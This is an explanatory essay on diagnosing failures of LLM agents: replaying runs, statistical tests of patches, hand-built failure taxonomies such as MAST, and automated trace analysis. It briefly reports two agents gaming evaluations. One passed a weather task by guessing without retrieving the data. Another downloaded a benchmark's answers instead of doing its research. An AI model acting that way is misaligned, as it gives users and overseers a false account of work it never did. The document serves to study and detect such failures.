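SymTrace, a system that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Repair or Resample?*, saves most of this. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and checks each of their requests against the recorded one. If the two match, SymTrace returns the recorded response. If they differ, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace applies the change and reconnects the agents to the live model and tools.

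Everything after the change has to run live because the agent may make requests that it didn't make in the original run. Replaying recorded responses throughout is still useful for checking the harness, such as whether new code handles old responses correctly, but it doesn't show what the model would have done differently.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. Restarting a task from scratch reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of attempts. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure and then continuing live reproduced it in 80.8%. In the 71% of cases with only two or three steps to replay, the advantage over restarting was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more steps it was about 26 points, so replay should be most useful for long runs.

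### Same inputs, different outputs

A language model normally chooses each piece of text at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some variation remains in practice even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite findings that a model's output can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. Both can change how numbers are rounded, and a tiny difference may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

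They also sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company at a temperature of 1. None of four comparable calls reproduced the same text, while all 34 calls to a server they controlled did. Four calls are very few, but a team that uses a hosted model shouldn't assume it can repeat a run exactly.

The environment can also contain hidden randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated tool environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. A fixed script replaced the model, and the tools failed at random. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random-number sequence. After they added it, every copy matched the original.

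A team should therefore compare a restored run with the original, or with one rebuilt from the recorded steps, not just with another copy. Checking only the final result would have missed the problem, because the script retried failed tools and always ended with the same grade.

### Success by chance

Suppose the unmodified refund agent chooses the right kettle in 40% of re-runs. One success after a patch is then weak evidence that the patch worked, because the agent would succeed 40% of the time even with a useless patch.

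Ten runs with the patch and ten without are better, but often still too few. Say the agent succeeds seven times with the patch and four times without it. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the patch had no effect. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 11 successes over 20 runs, and 31,060 of them (18.5%) give the patched runs seven or more. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to a *p*-value of 0.37.

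| Successes without the patch | Successes with the patch | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.06 |
| 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 0.01 |

The shop would need roughly 40 runs with the change and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 40% to 70%. It would need far fewer if the unmodified agent almost never succeeded.

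The success rate of failed runs continued without any change varies widely between systems. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to a step marked as a mistake, then continued them both with the step unchanged and with a correction. Each row below covers 50 failed runs.

| System and benchmark | Success, step unchanged | Success, step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat on GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 42.1% | 49.4% |
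| MathChat on OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| ChatDev on MMLU (exam questions) | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MetaGPT on MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| Magentic-One on GAIA (assistant tasks) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX on BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 9.5% | 5.8% |

In the corrected runs, nearly all of MetaGPT's successes on MMLU depended on the correction, while most of MathChat's on GSMPlus would probably have happened without it. The repairs seem about equally good for both systems if we look only at those runs.

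Even a clear gain over unchanged re-runs does not prove that the diagnosis was right, because the stronger model that wrote the corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have done some of the agent's work. A placebo change helps to separate these explanations. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), small models rewrote either the most suspicious part of a faulty program or a random part of the same length. Rewriting the suspicious part succeeded only 3.2 percentage points more often, and writing a new program worked better than either.

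Luan and colleagues found more benefit from targeted re-runs. Starting again from the beginning, with up to three attempts, repaired 6.9% of their failed runs. A single re-run from a suspicious step, with an instruction based on the symptoms, repaired 20.1%, while a single re-run from a random step without such an instruction repaired 3.7%. The two single re-runs differed in both the starting step and the instruction, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

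A rerun can also succeed while the original fault remains. One of their tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents never retrieved the weather data. On a fresh attempt, an agent answered 30%, said it was relying on general historical patterns, and passed.

### Using re-runs to check a diagnosis

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of test into an automatic debugging method. It splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reason. For each part, a language model suggests which step was faulty and writes a change to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then restores the run at that step and continues it three times with the change.

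The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if at least two carry out the change faithfully but the runs neither succeed nor make meaningful progress. In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file, but the agent already had the file open, and telling it to open the file changed nothing.

| Tasks | Runs that succeeded after the change | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
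|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The remaining diagnoses were partially validated, meaning that the change brought progress but not success.)

Many results were inconclusive because the agents could not do what the change required. One browsing agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for it. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

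The 49.0% on GSMPlus is hard to interpret because the main results do not include unmodified re-runs. That figure came from a MathChat system, and Huang and colleagues found that unmodified re-runs of MathChat on the same benchmark succeeded 42.1% of the time. The two studies used different models and corrections, so the 42.1% is only a rough baseline.

The two-out-of-three rule has the same weakness. If an unmodified run succeeds with probability *p*, a useless change will pass with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That is 35% when *p* is 40%, but only about 0.3% when *p* is 3%, which is close to the success rate of unmodified GAIA runs in the earlier table. Chance therefore probably explains few of the validated GAIA diagnoses, though unmodified runs may succeed more often on the easiest tasks. *VERSE* (2026) requires a second replay to succeed as well, so a useless repair would pass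 16% of the time when *p* is 40%.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a re-run to improve the diagnosis. The method names a suspect step, applies a patch written for that diagnosis and replays the run. If the run now succeeds, the method compares the two runs and refines the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on structured tool-use traces. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the study also included placebo patches and patches at the wrong step, which are the right controls for the problem above. The study did not measure how faithfully the replay restored the original state.

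Re-running the agent does not always improve diagnosis much when the record is already good. On the TraceElephant benchmark, it raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Measuring where the chance of success falls

Another approach needs no suspect. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from many points in each failed run and measured how often they went on to succeed:

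drop at step *t* = success rate from just before step *t* − success rate from just after it

A failed run ends with zero chance of success, so the drops along the way add up to the agent's success rate at the start. If the refund agent handles the kettle request correctly 40% of the time, and choosing A-118 at span 4 makes success impossible, the entire 40-point drop occurs there. This locates the step, but to explain why the agent chose A-118, the engineer still has to change something the model saw, such as the order of the list.

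Shen and colleagues used these measurements to check four LLM judges that had read 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. They measured 95 of the marked steps directly, and at 64 of them (67%) the success rate did not drop. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Some measurements used only 16 continuations on either side of the step, which gives a standard error of up to 18 points, so some small drops may have been missed. The runs also came from just 21 of 150 tasks, because the method only works on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Even so, this is strong evidence that mistakes that look decisive in a trace often have little effect on the outcome.

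Some runs have no clear turning point. *Before the Fall* reports a search for the shortest opening stretch of a failed run after which the agent keeps failing. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had such a turning point, 5 were already lost at the start, and 7 gave unstable results.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim in one of two ways:

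- *A re-run for the case in question.* The researcher restores the state, removes or alters only the suspected item, and continues the same agent. Unless the replay is exact, this takes repeated runs.
- *A tested method of prediction.* The researcher may rely on a method that reads traces, but only after checking it on a representative set of failures whose causes re-runs have confirmed. The report should give its error rates and uncertainty.

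They also ask for a replay certificate, which measures how well restored runs match the original when nothing has been changed. If the claim is about one exact sequence of events, the runs should match step by step. If it is about success rates, the rates only need to agree within a margin set in advance.

None of the earlier methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, including DoVer and REFLECT, reports such a certificate. Their own two experiments do not apply the full standard either, so nobody yet knows how much work it would take or how many published diagnoses would meet it. For the refund shop, running the unmodified case alongside the modified one is both the most valuable part of the standard and the easiest.

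### Side effects, changed data and cost

A live re-run of the kettle case could refund the customer again. Returning the recorded "accepted" response avoids this, but the test system then contains no refund, so a later step that looks for one will fail. According to Luan and colleagues, replay remains valid if the replayed steps made no lasting change that later steps need, if the team can reset the environment and safely repeat the change, or if a saved copy of the service restores the change.

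Outside data can cause trouble even when the agent only reads it. In one replay by Shen and colleagues, Wikipedia's interface rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. The problem is worse for the shop, because its records now show A-118 as refunded. An agent that looks up the orders again may well choose A-164 for that reason alone, and the engineer would wrongly credit the patch. Giving the agent the recorded order list avoids this. Exact replay isn't always possible, and Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs (74%).

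The method also needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, which is a lot of computation for agents that take about 60 steps. Testing a single suspicion about the refund agent takes much less. Forty runs each way, at under six seconds a run, would take less than eight minutes. Testing all 2,000 of a month's wrong runs this way would take 160,000 re-runs, more than three times the shop's live traffic, so it would make sense to test only a few examples of each kind of failure.

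### Several changes can rescue the same run

Ma and colleagues found that different changes could each repair the same failed task. The museum example was similar, since correcting either the searcher or the checker would have been enough. In the kettle case, swapping the list, adding delivery dates and telling the model to ask the customer might each produce the right refund.

A successful re-run shows that a change was enough in that case, but not that it addresses the only cause or would make a good permanent repair. Swapping the list would help this customer but harm a later customer whose older kettle is the cracked one. To choose between repairs, the shop has to try them on many tasks, as discussed in "Measuring whether a change helped".

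### When nobody can repeat the run

Often the environment is gone, or the team never saved it. If the full input to span 4 was saved, the engineer can repeat that one model call with and without a change and compare which order the model picks. No tools run, so there are no side effects. The test covers only the choice of order and not what would have followed, but for the refund agent that choice is most of what the engineer needs to explain. If the input is missing too, the engineer can build a similar case with invented orders, which tests the suspected mechanism but not the original run.

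An engineer who cannot re-run the steps after a change can predict their outcome as a last resort. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the method in *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step and re-runs the rest where possible, and otherwise predicts it. The shop could do the same if it first compared such predictions with real re-runs of similar cases. Without that check, an engineer should record the explanation as a suspicion and save the missing state next time.

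## Building a list of failure types by hand

Re-running the kettle case can show why the agent refunded the wrong order, but not whether the shop should fix that failure first. One run doesn't show how common a failure is (the fifth premise), so a team that repairs whatever it saw last may be working on something rare or harmless. To choose better, the team needs a list of failure types with a count of each. A failure type is a named class of failures that recur across runs and share a mechanism. Error analysis is the practice of building that list by reading traces.

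### From notes to types

A widely taught version comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, whose course on evaluating AI products has had more than 5,000 students. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, borrow its vocabulary from qualitative social research, where "coding" means labelling text. The steps are:

1. Gather traces that represent real use. A team without users can generate requests.
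2. Read each trace and write free notes on anything that went wrong (*open coding*).
3. If several things went wrong, start by noting only the first.
4. Group similar notes into named failure types (*axial coding*).
5. Count the failures of each type.
6. Keep reading until new traces stop revealing types or changing existing ones (*theoretical saturation*).

For the kettle run, the note might be "Customer had two kettles, agent refunded the older one without asking." A note about the same mistake with two toasters would go in the same group, "wrong-order refund".

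Step 3 excludes errors caused by an earlier error from the count. In Jarmak's example, one planning error causes four visible defects, so counting all four would make the problem look four times as common as it is. To find the first error, annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, started at the failing test and repeatedly asked which earlier step had led to the problem, until they reached a step with no error before it.

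This rule leaves out independent mistakes later in the same run, so failures that tend to happen late will look rarer than they are. Husain and Shankar allow annotators to tag every independent failure if they have time.

The notes should describe problems without explaining them. *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's full collection of advice, recommends waiting to look for root causes until the team has decided what to fix, because annotators then write better notes and get through more traces. It also recommends recording problems the model did not cause, such as a missing feature.

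Grouping takes more judgement. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as "login issues", although they need different repairs. A reasonable test for the shop is whether one repair would probably fix most cases in a group.

### How much to read, and who should read it

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend a pool of at least 100 varied traces. A person annotates the first 30 without help, because a model's early guesses can bias their judgement. An AI agent can then search the rest for similar failures while the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The team keeps reading past 100 for as long as it is still learning from the traces.

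This is an efficient way to discover failure types, but it conflicts with step 5 because the counts partly reflect how the agent searched. Estimating prevalence still requires a random sample or known sampling rates.

Saturation is also weaker than it sounds. As the earlier sampling arithmetic showed, a failure in 0.4% of runs has about a two-thirds chance of being absent from 100 random traces. A simple estimate, due to Good and Turing, helps here:

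chance that the next trace shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / traces read

If three failure types have each turned up only once in 100 random traces, about 3% of further traces should contain a type not yet on the list. Whether that is low enough to stop reviewing traces depends on how bad an unseen failure could be.

*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies have one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", make the final decisions. At the shop this might be an experienced customer-service manager. Larger organisations may need several annotators, who should label the same traces independently before discussing them.

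The team should repeat the analysis after new features, prompt changes, model switches, major bug fixes and incidents, because lists of failure types go out of date. hamel.dev suggests weekly analysis for new systems until the failure patterns settle, and perhaps monthly for mature ones. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) followed a system that software repeatedly redesigned. Of the 28 failure types from midway through the redesigns, 12 no longer occurred by the 92nd round.

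### Counting and costing the refund failures

At the shop, 100 random traces would contain only about four wrong runs, too few to rank the failure types. The usual advice on sample size suits products that fail more often. The manager therefore reads runs flagged by the LLM judge described earlier. About 40% of its flags are correct, so 250 flagged traces yield about 100 wrong runs. Reading all 250 takes 21 hours.

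If the judge catches every type of failure equally well, each wrong run in the sample represents 20 of the month's 2,000. The manager estimated the costs per case.

| Failure type | Count in 100 wrong runs | Cost per case | Cost per month | Rank by count | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for details the customer already gave | 38 | $1 | $760 | 1 | 4 |
| Passes a routine refund to staff | 27 | $4 | $2,160 | 2 | 3 |
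| Promises the wrong payment date | 18 | $2 | $720 | 3 | 5 |
| Refunds the wrong order | 10 | $15 | $3,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Refunds the same order twice | 7 | $60 | $8,400 | 5 | 1 |

The rarest type accounts for more than half of the total cost. It would still rank first unless a double refund costs less than about $21, so the manager's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Sampling error matters more, because with 7 cases in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, or roughly $3,400 to $16,700 a month. The gap between $760 and $720 is too small to rank those two types.

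Counting failures without estimating what each type costs can lead to a worse choice than not counting at all. If the team fixes whichever type it saw last, it will pick each type about as often as that type occurs, and would save $1,890 a month on average. Fixing the most common type would save only $760 a month.

The last failure a team saw is often the last one a customer complained about. Customers who receive two refunds have little reason to complain, so this team might never notice the duplicate refunds, which are its most expensive failure.

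The effort a repair takes also matters. If one line in the prompt would stop the agent from asking for the same details twice, the shop might as well add it today.

### MAST, a ready-made list

A team could skip the open coding and use a published list. The best-known one for agents is probably MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 2025. Its creators studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and revised the list over repeated tests of whether annotators agreed. They reached a kappa of 0.88. MAST has 14 types:

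| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
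| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

Some of the shop's failures fit. Asking for details twice could be lost conversation history, and the kettle run could be a failure to ask for clarification. But the clarification label omits the useful detail that the trouble starts when a customer has two orders for the same product. A wrong payment date doesn't clearly fit any of the types.

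Researchers who have applied MAST to other systems report similar difficulties. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to single agents that operate a computer. The paper removes failure types that need several agents, reinterprets others, and gives prominence to errors in locating things on the screen. It also splits repeated steps into two types, depending on whether the agent failed to replan or ignored feedback.

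The list can also have too few types to cover failures in systems with several agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and hold private information. Two of its five failure types for discovery and delegation have no counterpart in MAST. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two of three case studies fit MAST, but the third did not map cleanly to a single type.

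*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports better consistency, with 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure type in each failed run. It also warns that comparing systems on some MAST types can mislead, because several types can occur only if agents communicate. A system whose agents rarely communicate will score well on those types whatever its quality.

### A general list or the team's own

Cemri and colleagues, some of whom created MAST, tested it against lists derived from each system's own traces. Software wrote these lists, so the experiment helps compare general and specific lists but does not test manual error analysis. Across the lists for six domains, any two shared an average of only 14% of their combined types. When the researchers mapped the types to broad families, the overlap rose to 50%.

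The more practical test was whether a specific list helped improve an agent. In the table, the mathematics result comes from redesigning an agent using feedback about its failures, and the coding results come from agents checking their own work against a list.

| Task | No list | MAST | List from own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, 655 | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Coding with Claude Code, 150 sessions | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
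| Coding with SWE-agent, 50 tasks | 60% | 68% | 70% |

(Without a list, the mathematics system and SWE-agent still received free-text feedback, while Claude Code received none.)

The specific list did best each time, but not by much. It beat MAST by one task with SWE-agent and five sessions with Claude Code, and the mathematics result comes from a single search. MAST alone produced between 40% and 80% of the improvement, so a general list is a decent start for a team that has none.

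It would still be better to write the free-form notes first, then consult MAST to check for anything missing from them. *AI Evals* warns that reviewers who start with detailed criteria can focus so much on checking each item that they overlook everything else.

### Making the labels repeatable

The shop's table is useful only if someone else, or the same manager next month, would count roughly the same things. Published agreement figures are often high, but usually only after a lot of practice. In *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students labelled reports of bugs in agent software, stopping regularly to discuss their labels. Their agreement was slight at first and only moderate after 30% of the data. By the end, kappa was at least 0.93, and a moderator settled the remaining disputes. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts needed five rounds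 of labelling and revision to reach 0.85.

Ordinary product teams may do much worse. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, reports that kappa is often as low as 0.2 to 0.3, and that annotators tired from labeling hundreds of samples can miss half the defects.

An overall agreement score can also hide a category that annotators label inconsistently. Three annotators labelled the 536 failed runs in the study by Luan and colleagues. They agreed well on what kind of step had failed (kappa 0.81) but poorly on whether a run showed repeated or stalled progress (0.37), so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for that category.

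Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare types. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), labels for a type called "the drift" matched 94% of the time, but kappa was 0.32. Suppose two annotators at the shop each mark 5 of 100 runs as double refunds, but only two runs are marked by both. They agree on 94% of runs, and kappa is 0.37. The priority table would show the same number of double refunds with either annotator's labels, even though they disagree on six of the eight runs that at least one of them marked.

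Failure types in a hand-built list can have overlapping definitions. TRAIL, a benchmark of expert-annotated traces, has one category for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points to a step where an agent skipped a planned search and that one behaviour received both labels. Adding up TRAIL's categories would count that failure twice.

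A written definition for the shop could be quite short:

- **Wrong-order refund.** The agent refunds an order other than the one the customer meant.
- *Include:* the customer has two kettles and the agent refunds the wrong one.
- *Exclude:* the right order with the wrong amount, or a second refund of an order already refunded.
- *If the customer's meaning is unclear:* mark "cannot tell" and ask the manager.

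Even with one expert in charge, a second person should independently label some of the traces. *CodeTracer* did this for a random 15% of its traces and found a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step. A 15% sample of the shop's 100 wrong runs would contain only one or two wrong-order refunds, which is too few for a useful kappa on that type. Reading the disagreements could still expose a vague definition.

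*AI Evals* recommends adding a rule or example for each disputed case and then relabelling the affected traces. To make that possible, the shop should store the annotator, the date and the version of the list with every label. Two annotators can still agree and be wrong if they misunderstand the refund policy in the same way.

### Whether error analysis improves products

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study showing that manual error analysis improves a product. The support for it comes from practitioners' experience. *AI Evals* describes its own advice as "sharp opinions", and Husain and Shankar sell a course on the subject. The lack of a controlled study matters because they report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects.

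In the closest experiments, Cemri and colleagues tested machine-written lists, and in earlier work by Manglik and colleagues, experts used reports compiled by software to improve a harness. Both suggest that organised information about failures helps people or software improve an agent. Neither compares a team that reads and counts traces with one that spends the same hours fixing complaints.

The case for counting at all is stronger, because a team cannot rank its failures by total cost without estimating how often each occurs. Whether the ranking is worth 21 hours depends on how wrong the team's guesses were. The shop can find out by having its engineers write down their expected top three before the manager starts reading. If they already listed double refunds first, they learned little from the exercise about where to start.

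## Automated analysis of large trace collections

One reply to the first premise is that people no longer have to do the reading. A language model could probably read all 50,000 of the refund shop's monthly runs in about a day, for a few cents each. Reading time would then no longer be the limit, and a bigger archive would be worth having because software could search all of it.

Automated analysis is the most serious objection to the argument against relying on more recording, and the objection is partly right. How much of it holds depends on what the software does with the traces. Some tools group similar traces, some search and summarise them for a person, and some propose explanations and test them on the whole collection.

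### Grouping similar traces

A worked example that OpenAI published with the consultancy Slalom shows how grouping works. In a simulated car company, a team of agents processed 1,000 invented orders for electric cars, and 992 of the runs left usable traces. An evaluation tool had already graded each run on five questions, such as whether the evidence supported the final decision. The analysis then goes as follows:

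1. Select the runs that failed a grade, ended badly or went to a person for review.
2. Condense each trace into a short document that covers the kind of order, the handoffs between agents, any problems found and the outcome.
3. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
4. Look for dense groups of documents, called clusters. Documents outside every cluster stay unassigned.
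5. Label each cluster with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere.
6. Rank the clusters by how common and how severe they are.

OpenAI warns that the document in step 2 limits what the clustering can find. If the document for the kettle run contained only "refund requested, refund issued, run completed", the run would look like thousands of correct refunds. The kettle run might not even reach step 2, because it ended normally and would pass step 1 only if a grader had noticed the mistake.

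The ranking in step 6 also needs care. The score is:

impact = share of traces in the cluster × severity-weighted share

If the second factor is the share times the average severity, as its name suggests, the score counts frequency twice. With the shop's costs as severities, double refunds would score 0.07 × 0.07 × 60, or 0.294, and routine refunds passed to staff would score 0.27 × 0.27 × 4, or 0.292. The scores would be nearly equal, although the double refunds cost almost four times as much in total. The example's severity weights depend on how a run ended, with 1 for completed, 2 for awaiting review and 3 for blocked or failed, so a silent failure gets the lowest weight because its run is marked as completed.

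A more useful number in the same example is lift, which shows where a pattern concentrates:

lift = pattern's share within a subset of runs / pattern's share overall

Wrong-order refunds occur in 18% of the shop's runs where the customer had two orders for the same product, and in 0.4% of all runs, a lift of 45. That would lead an engineer directly to the duplicate orders, but only if someone had recorded the number of matching orders as a field.

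The last step in OpenAI's example scores earlier events as possible causes of the visible problem. Closeness to the problem counts for 40% of the score and recurrence across runs for 30%. OpenAI says the score does not prove causality. In Zhu and Pu's synthetic traces, the fault began several steps before any visible damage. A score that rewards closeness would tend to pick the wrong step in such cases.

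*What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), by the vendor Atla, compares two ways of grouping a model's written notes on faulty steps. The simpler method put many notes into one prompt and asked a model for patterns. The other clustered embeddings of the notes and had a model describe each cluster. Clustering scored 87.5% for specificity, and the single prompt scored 54.7%. For example, the single prompt produced "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand over to a support agent.

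These percentages are rough because the LLM judge that produced them recognised only about 71% of the patterns that people considered specific. A specific description can also be wrong.

The bigger problem is that a judge can miss failed runs before clustering begins. The judge caught 55% of them when it read a whole trace at once, and 72% when it also had step-by-step notes. It still missed the other 28%, so no clustering method could group them.

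Repeating the analysis each month can also make failure types hard to track. Atla found that clustering from scratch each time discovered new types but lost track of the old ones, so a team could not tell whether a type had become rarer. Atla therefore pairs old clusters with new ones so that the total overlap in their members is as large as possible. The shop would need a similar method to compare double refunds in March and April.

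### Searching and summarising for a reviewer

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, leaves more of the work to a person. The user asks a question about a collection of runs, and the software answers it by querying a database and having a model read transcripts. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the usual pattern, in which a model answers the same question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers by cause.

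Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that Docent found agents on InterCode, a benchmark used in assessing cyber risk, calling software packages that their test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A team that looked only at the scores would have blamed the model for failures caused by the missing packages.

The current version also produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim, and it keeps the plan of queries and readings as an audit trail. Transluce's *Docent Agent* notes that a step can cite only the items it received directly, so a final step that received summaries cannot cite the original transcripts. A reviewer then has to follow the plan back to the transcripts.

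Somebody still has to define what the model should look for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent to analyse 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the judge. The researchers began with simple questions about behaviours such as tool use and self-correction, then refined them repeatedly, usually until each was a full decision tree in plain language. They could then compare how often agents succeeded with and without a given behaviour. This comparison covers every run but cannot show that the behaviour caused the success, because agents may, for example, check their work more often on tasks they already understand.

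Some runs are now too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing them. In its example, an agent used almost 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on a machine-learning research project, and 89% of them came from 79 sub-agents. The tool puts recorded events, token use and model-written labels on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. The timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on operations and writing the paper, with little sustained work on forming hypotheses.

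Pilditch and colleagues also explain that such a summary can mislead because analysts can reasonably choose different judge models, category wordings and units of analysis, and these choices can lead to different findings. They warn against "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Repeating a judgement or asking several models measures only consistency, so people still have to check some labels. Even a consistent label may describe something other than what the reader assumes. *Transect*, for example, labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what the sub-agent did.

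### Testing hypotheses on every trace

Insights Generator, the system by Manglik and colleagues, goes further than grouping or summarising because it tests its own findings. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, runs the analysis:

1. It sends out several *scouts*. Each scout is a model that reads a sample, typically 50 to 200 traces, and proposes hypotheses with supporting quotes.
2. The orchestrator picks the most promising hypotheses.
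3. An *investigator* takes one hypothesis and tests it on the whole collection. A cheaper model reads each trace and records the relevant fact, and ordinary code counts the results and compares groups of runs.
4. The investigator marks the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
5. The orchestrator repeats these steps if necessary, then writes a report containing only the confirmed findings. Each has a prevalence, cited traces and a suggested repair.

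The traces stay in a Python database that the models query by writing code, so the collection can be much larger than any model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

At the refund shop, a scout might notice three wrong refunds, each to a customer with two similar orders. An investigator would then have the cheaper model record how many orders matched the customer's description in each of the 50,000 runs. If someone had marked the wrong refunds, the investigator would find them in 18% of the runs with two matching orders and about 0.04% of the other runs.

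This design can find patterns that look harmless in a single run. In one collection of spreadsheet tasks, Manglik and colleagues found 17 runs in which the agent had tried the same setting to make Excel recalculate a file. The setting had no effect in that environment, and all 17 runs failed. Any one trace would look like a reasonable attempt at a repair. Reading every trace can also reveal rare events, such as an agent that skipped its research and downloaded the benchmark's answers.

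Every run in the test collections was already marked as a success or failure, an advantage the shop lacks. The system can work without such marks, but the experiments below do not show how well. If the shop used an LLM judge to mark its runs, the judge's errors would carry over into every comparison.

### What engineers did with the reports

Manglik and colleagues tested the reports on professional software engineers who build agents. Each engineer received one report without knowing its source, then had 90 minutes to improve an agent's harness for spreadsheets or two hours for APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The rival reports came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with sub-agents. Like the system under test, it had scouts and investigators, but it had no shared database. The scores are for held-out tasks.

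| Tasks | Engineers per group | Unmodified harness | Rival's report | Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| APEX-Agents | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On spreadsheets, the two groups differed by 14.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.016, 95% confidence interval 3.6 to 24.8). This is good evidence that one report was more useful than the other, but weaker evidence about the two systems, because everyone in a group had the same report, and another report from the same system might have been better or worse.

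The gain of 30.4 points over the unmodified harness is harder to attribute to the report. The engineers also had the traces and the code, and no group worked without a report, so nobody knows how much they would have improved the harness without it.

On APEX-Agents, the difference between the groups was about three of the 144 tasks and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053). The gain over the unmodified harness was one and a half tasks, and that figure depends on a single baseline run. When the researchers ran the unmodified harness five times on the same tasks for another experiment, it averaged 21.4%, which is higher than either group's score, so by that measure neither report helped.

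### Coding agents with and without a report

A second experiment replaced the engineers with a coding agent. In each round the agent edited the harness, the new harness produced fresh traces, and the analysis system wrote a new report. Some other versions of the agent received raw traces without a report, and others received only the harness's code. The table shows the share of held-out spreadsheet tasks solved and the number of APEX-Agents tasks solved out of 144. "Selected" is the round that did best on a separate validation set. "Best" is the round that did best on the test itself, so it overstates every method's performance.

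| What the coding agent received | Spreadsheets, trial 1 (selected) | Spreadsheets, trial 2 (selected) | APEX-Agents (selected) | APEX-Agents (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator's reports | 80% | 87.9% | 28 | 42 |
| Rival's reports | 76% | 81.8% | 23 | 32 |
| Raw traces, no report | not run | 82.8% | 39 | 39 |
| Only the harness's code | 80% | 75.8% | 35 | 35 |
| Nothing (unmodified harness) | 41–44% | not reported | 30.8 | 30.8 |

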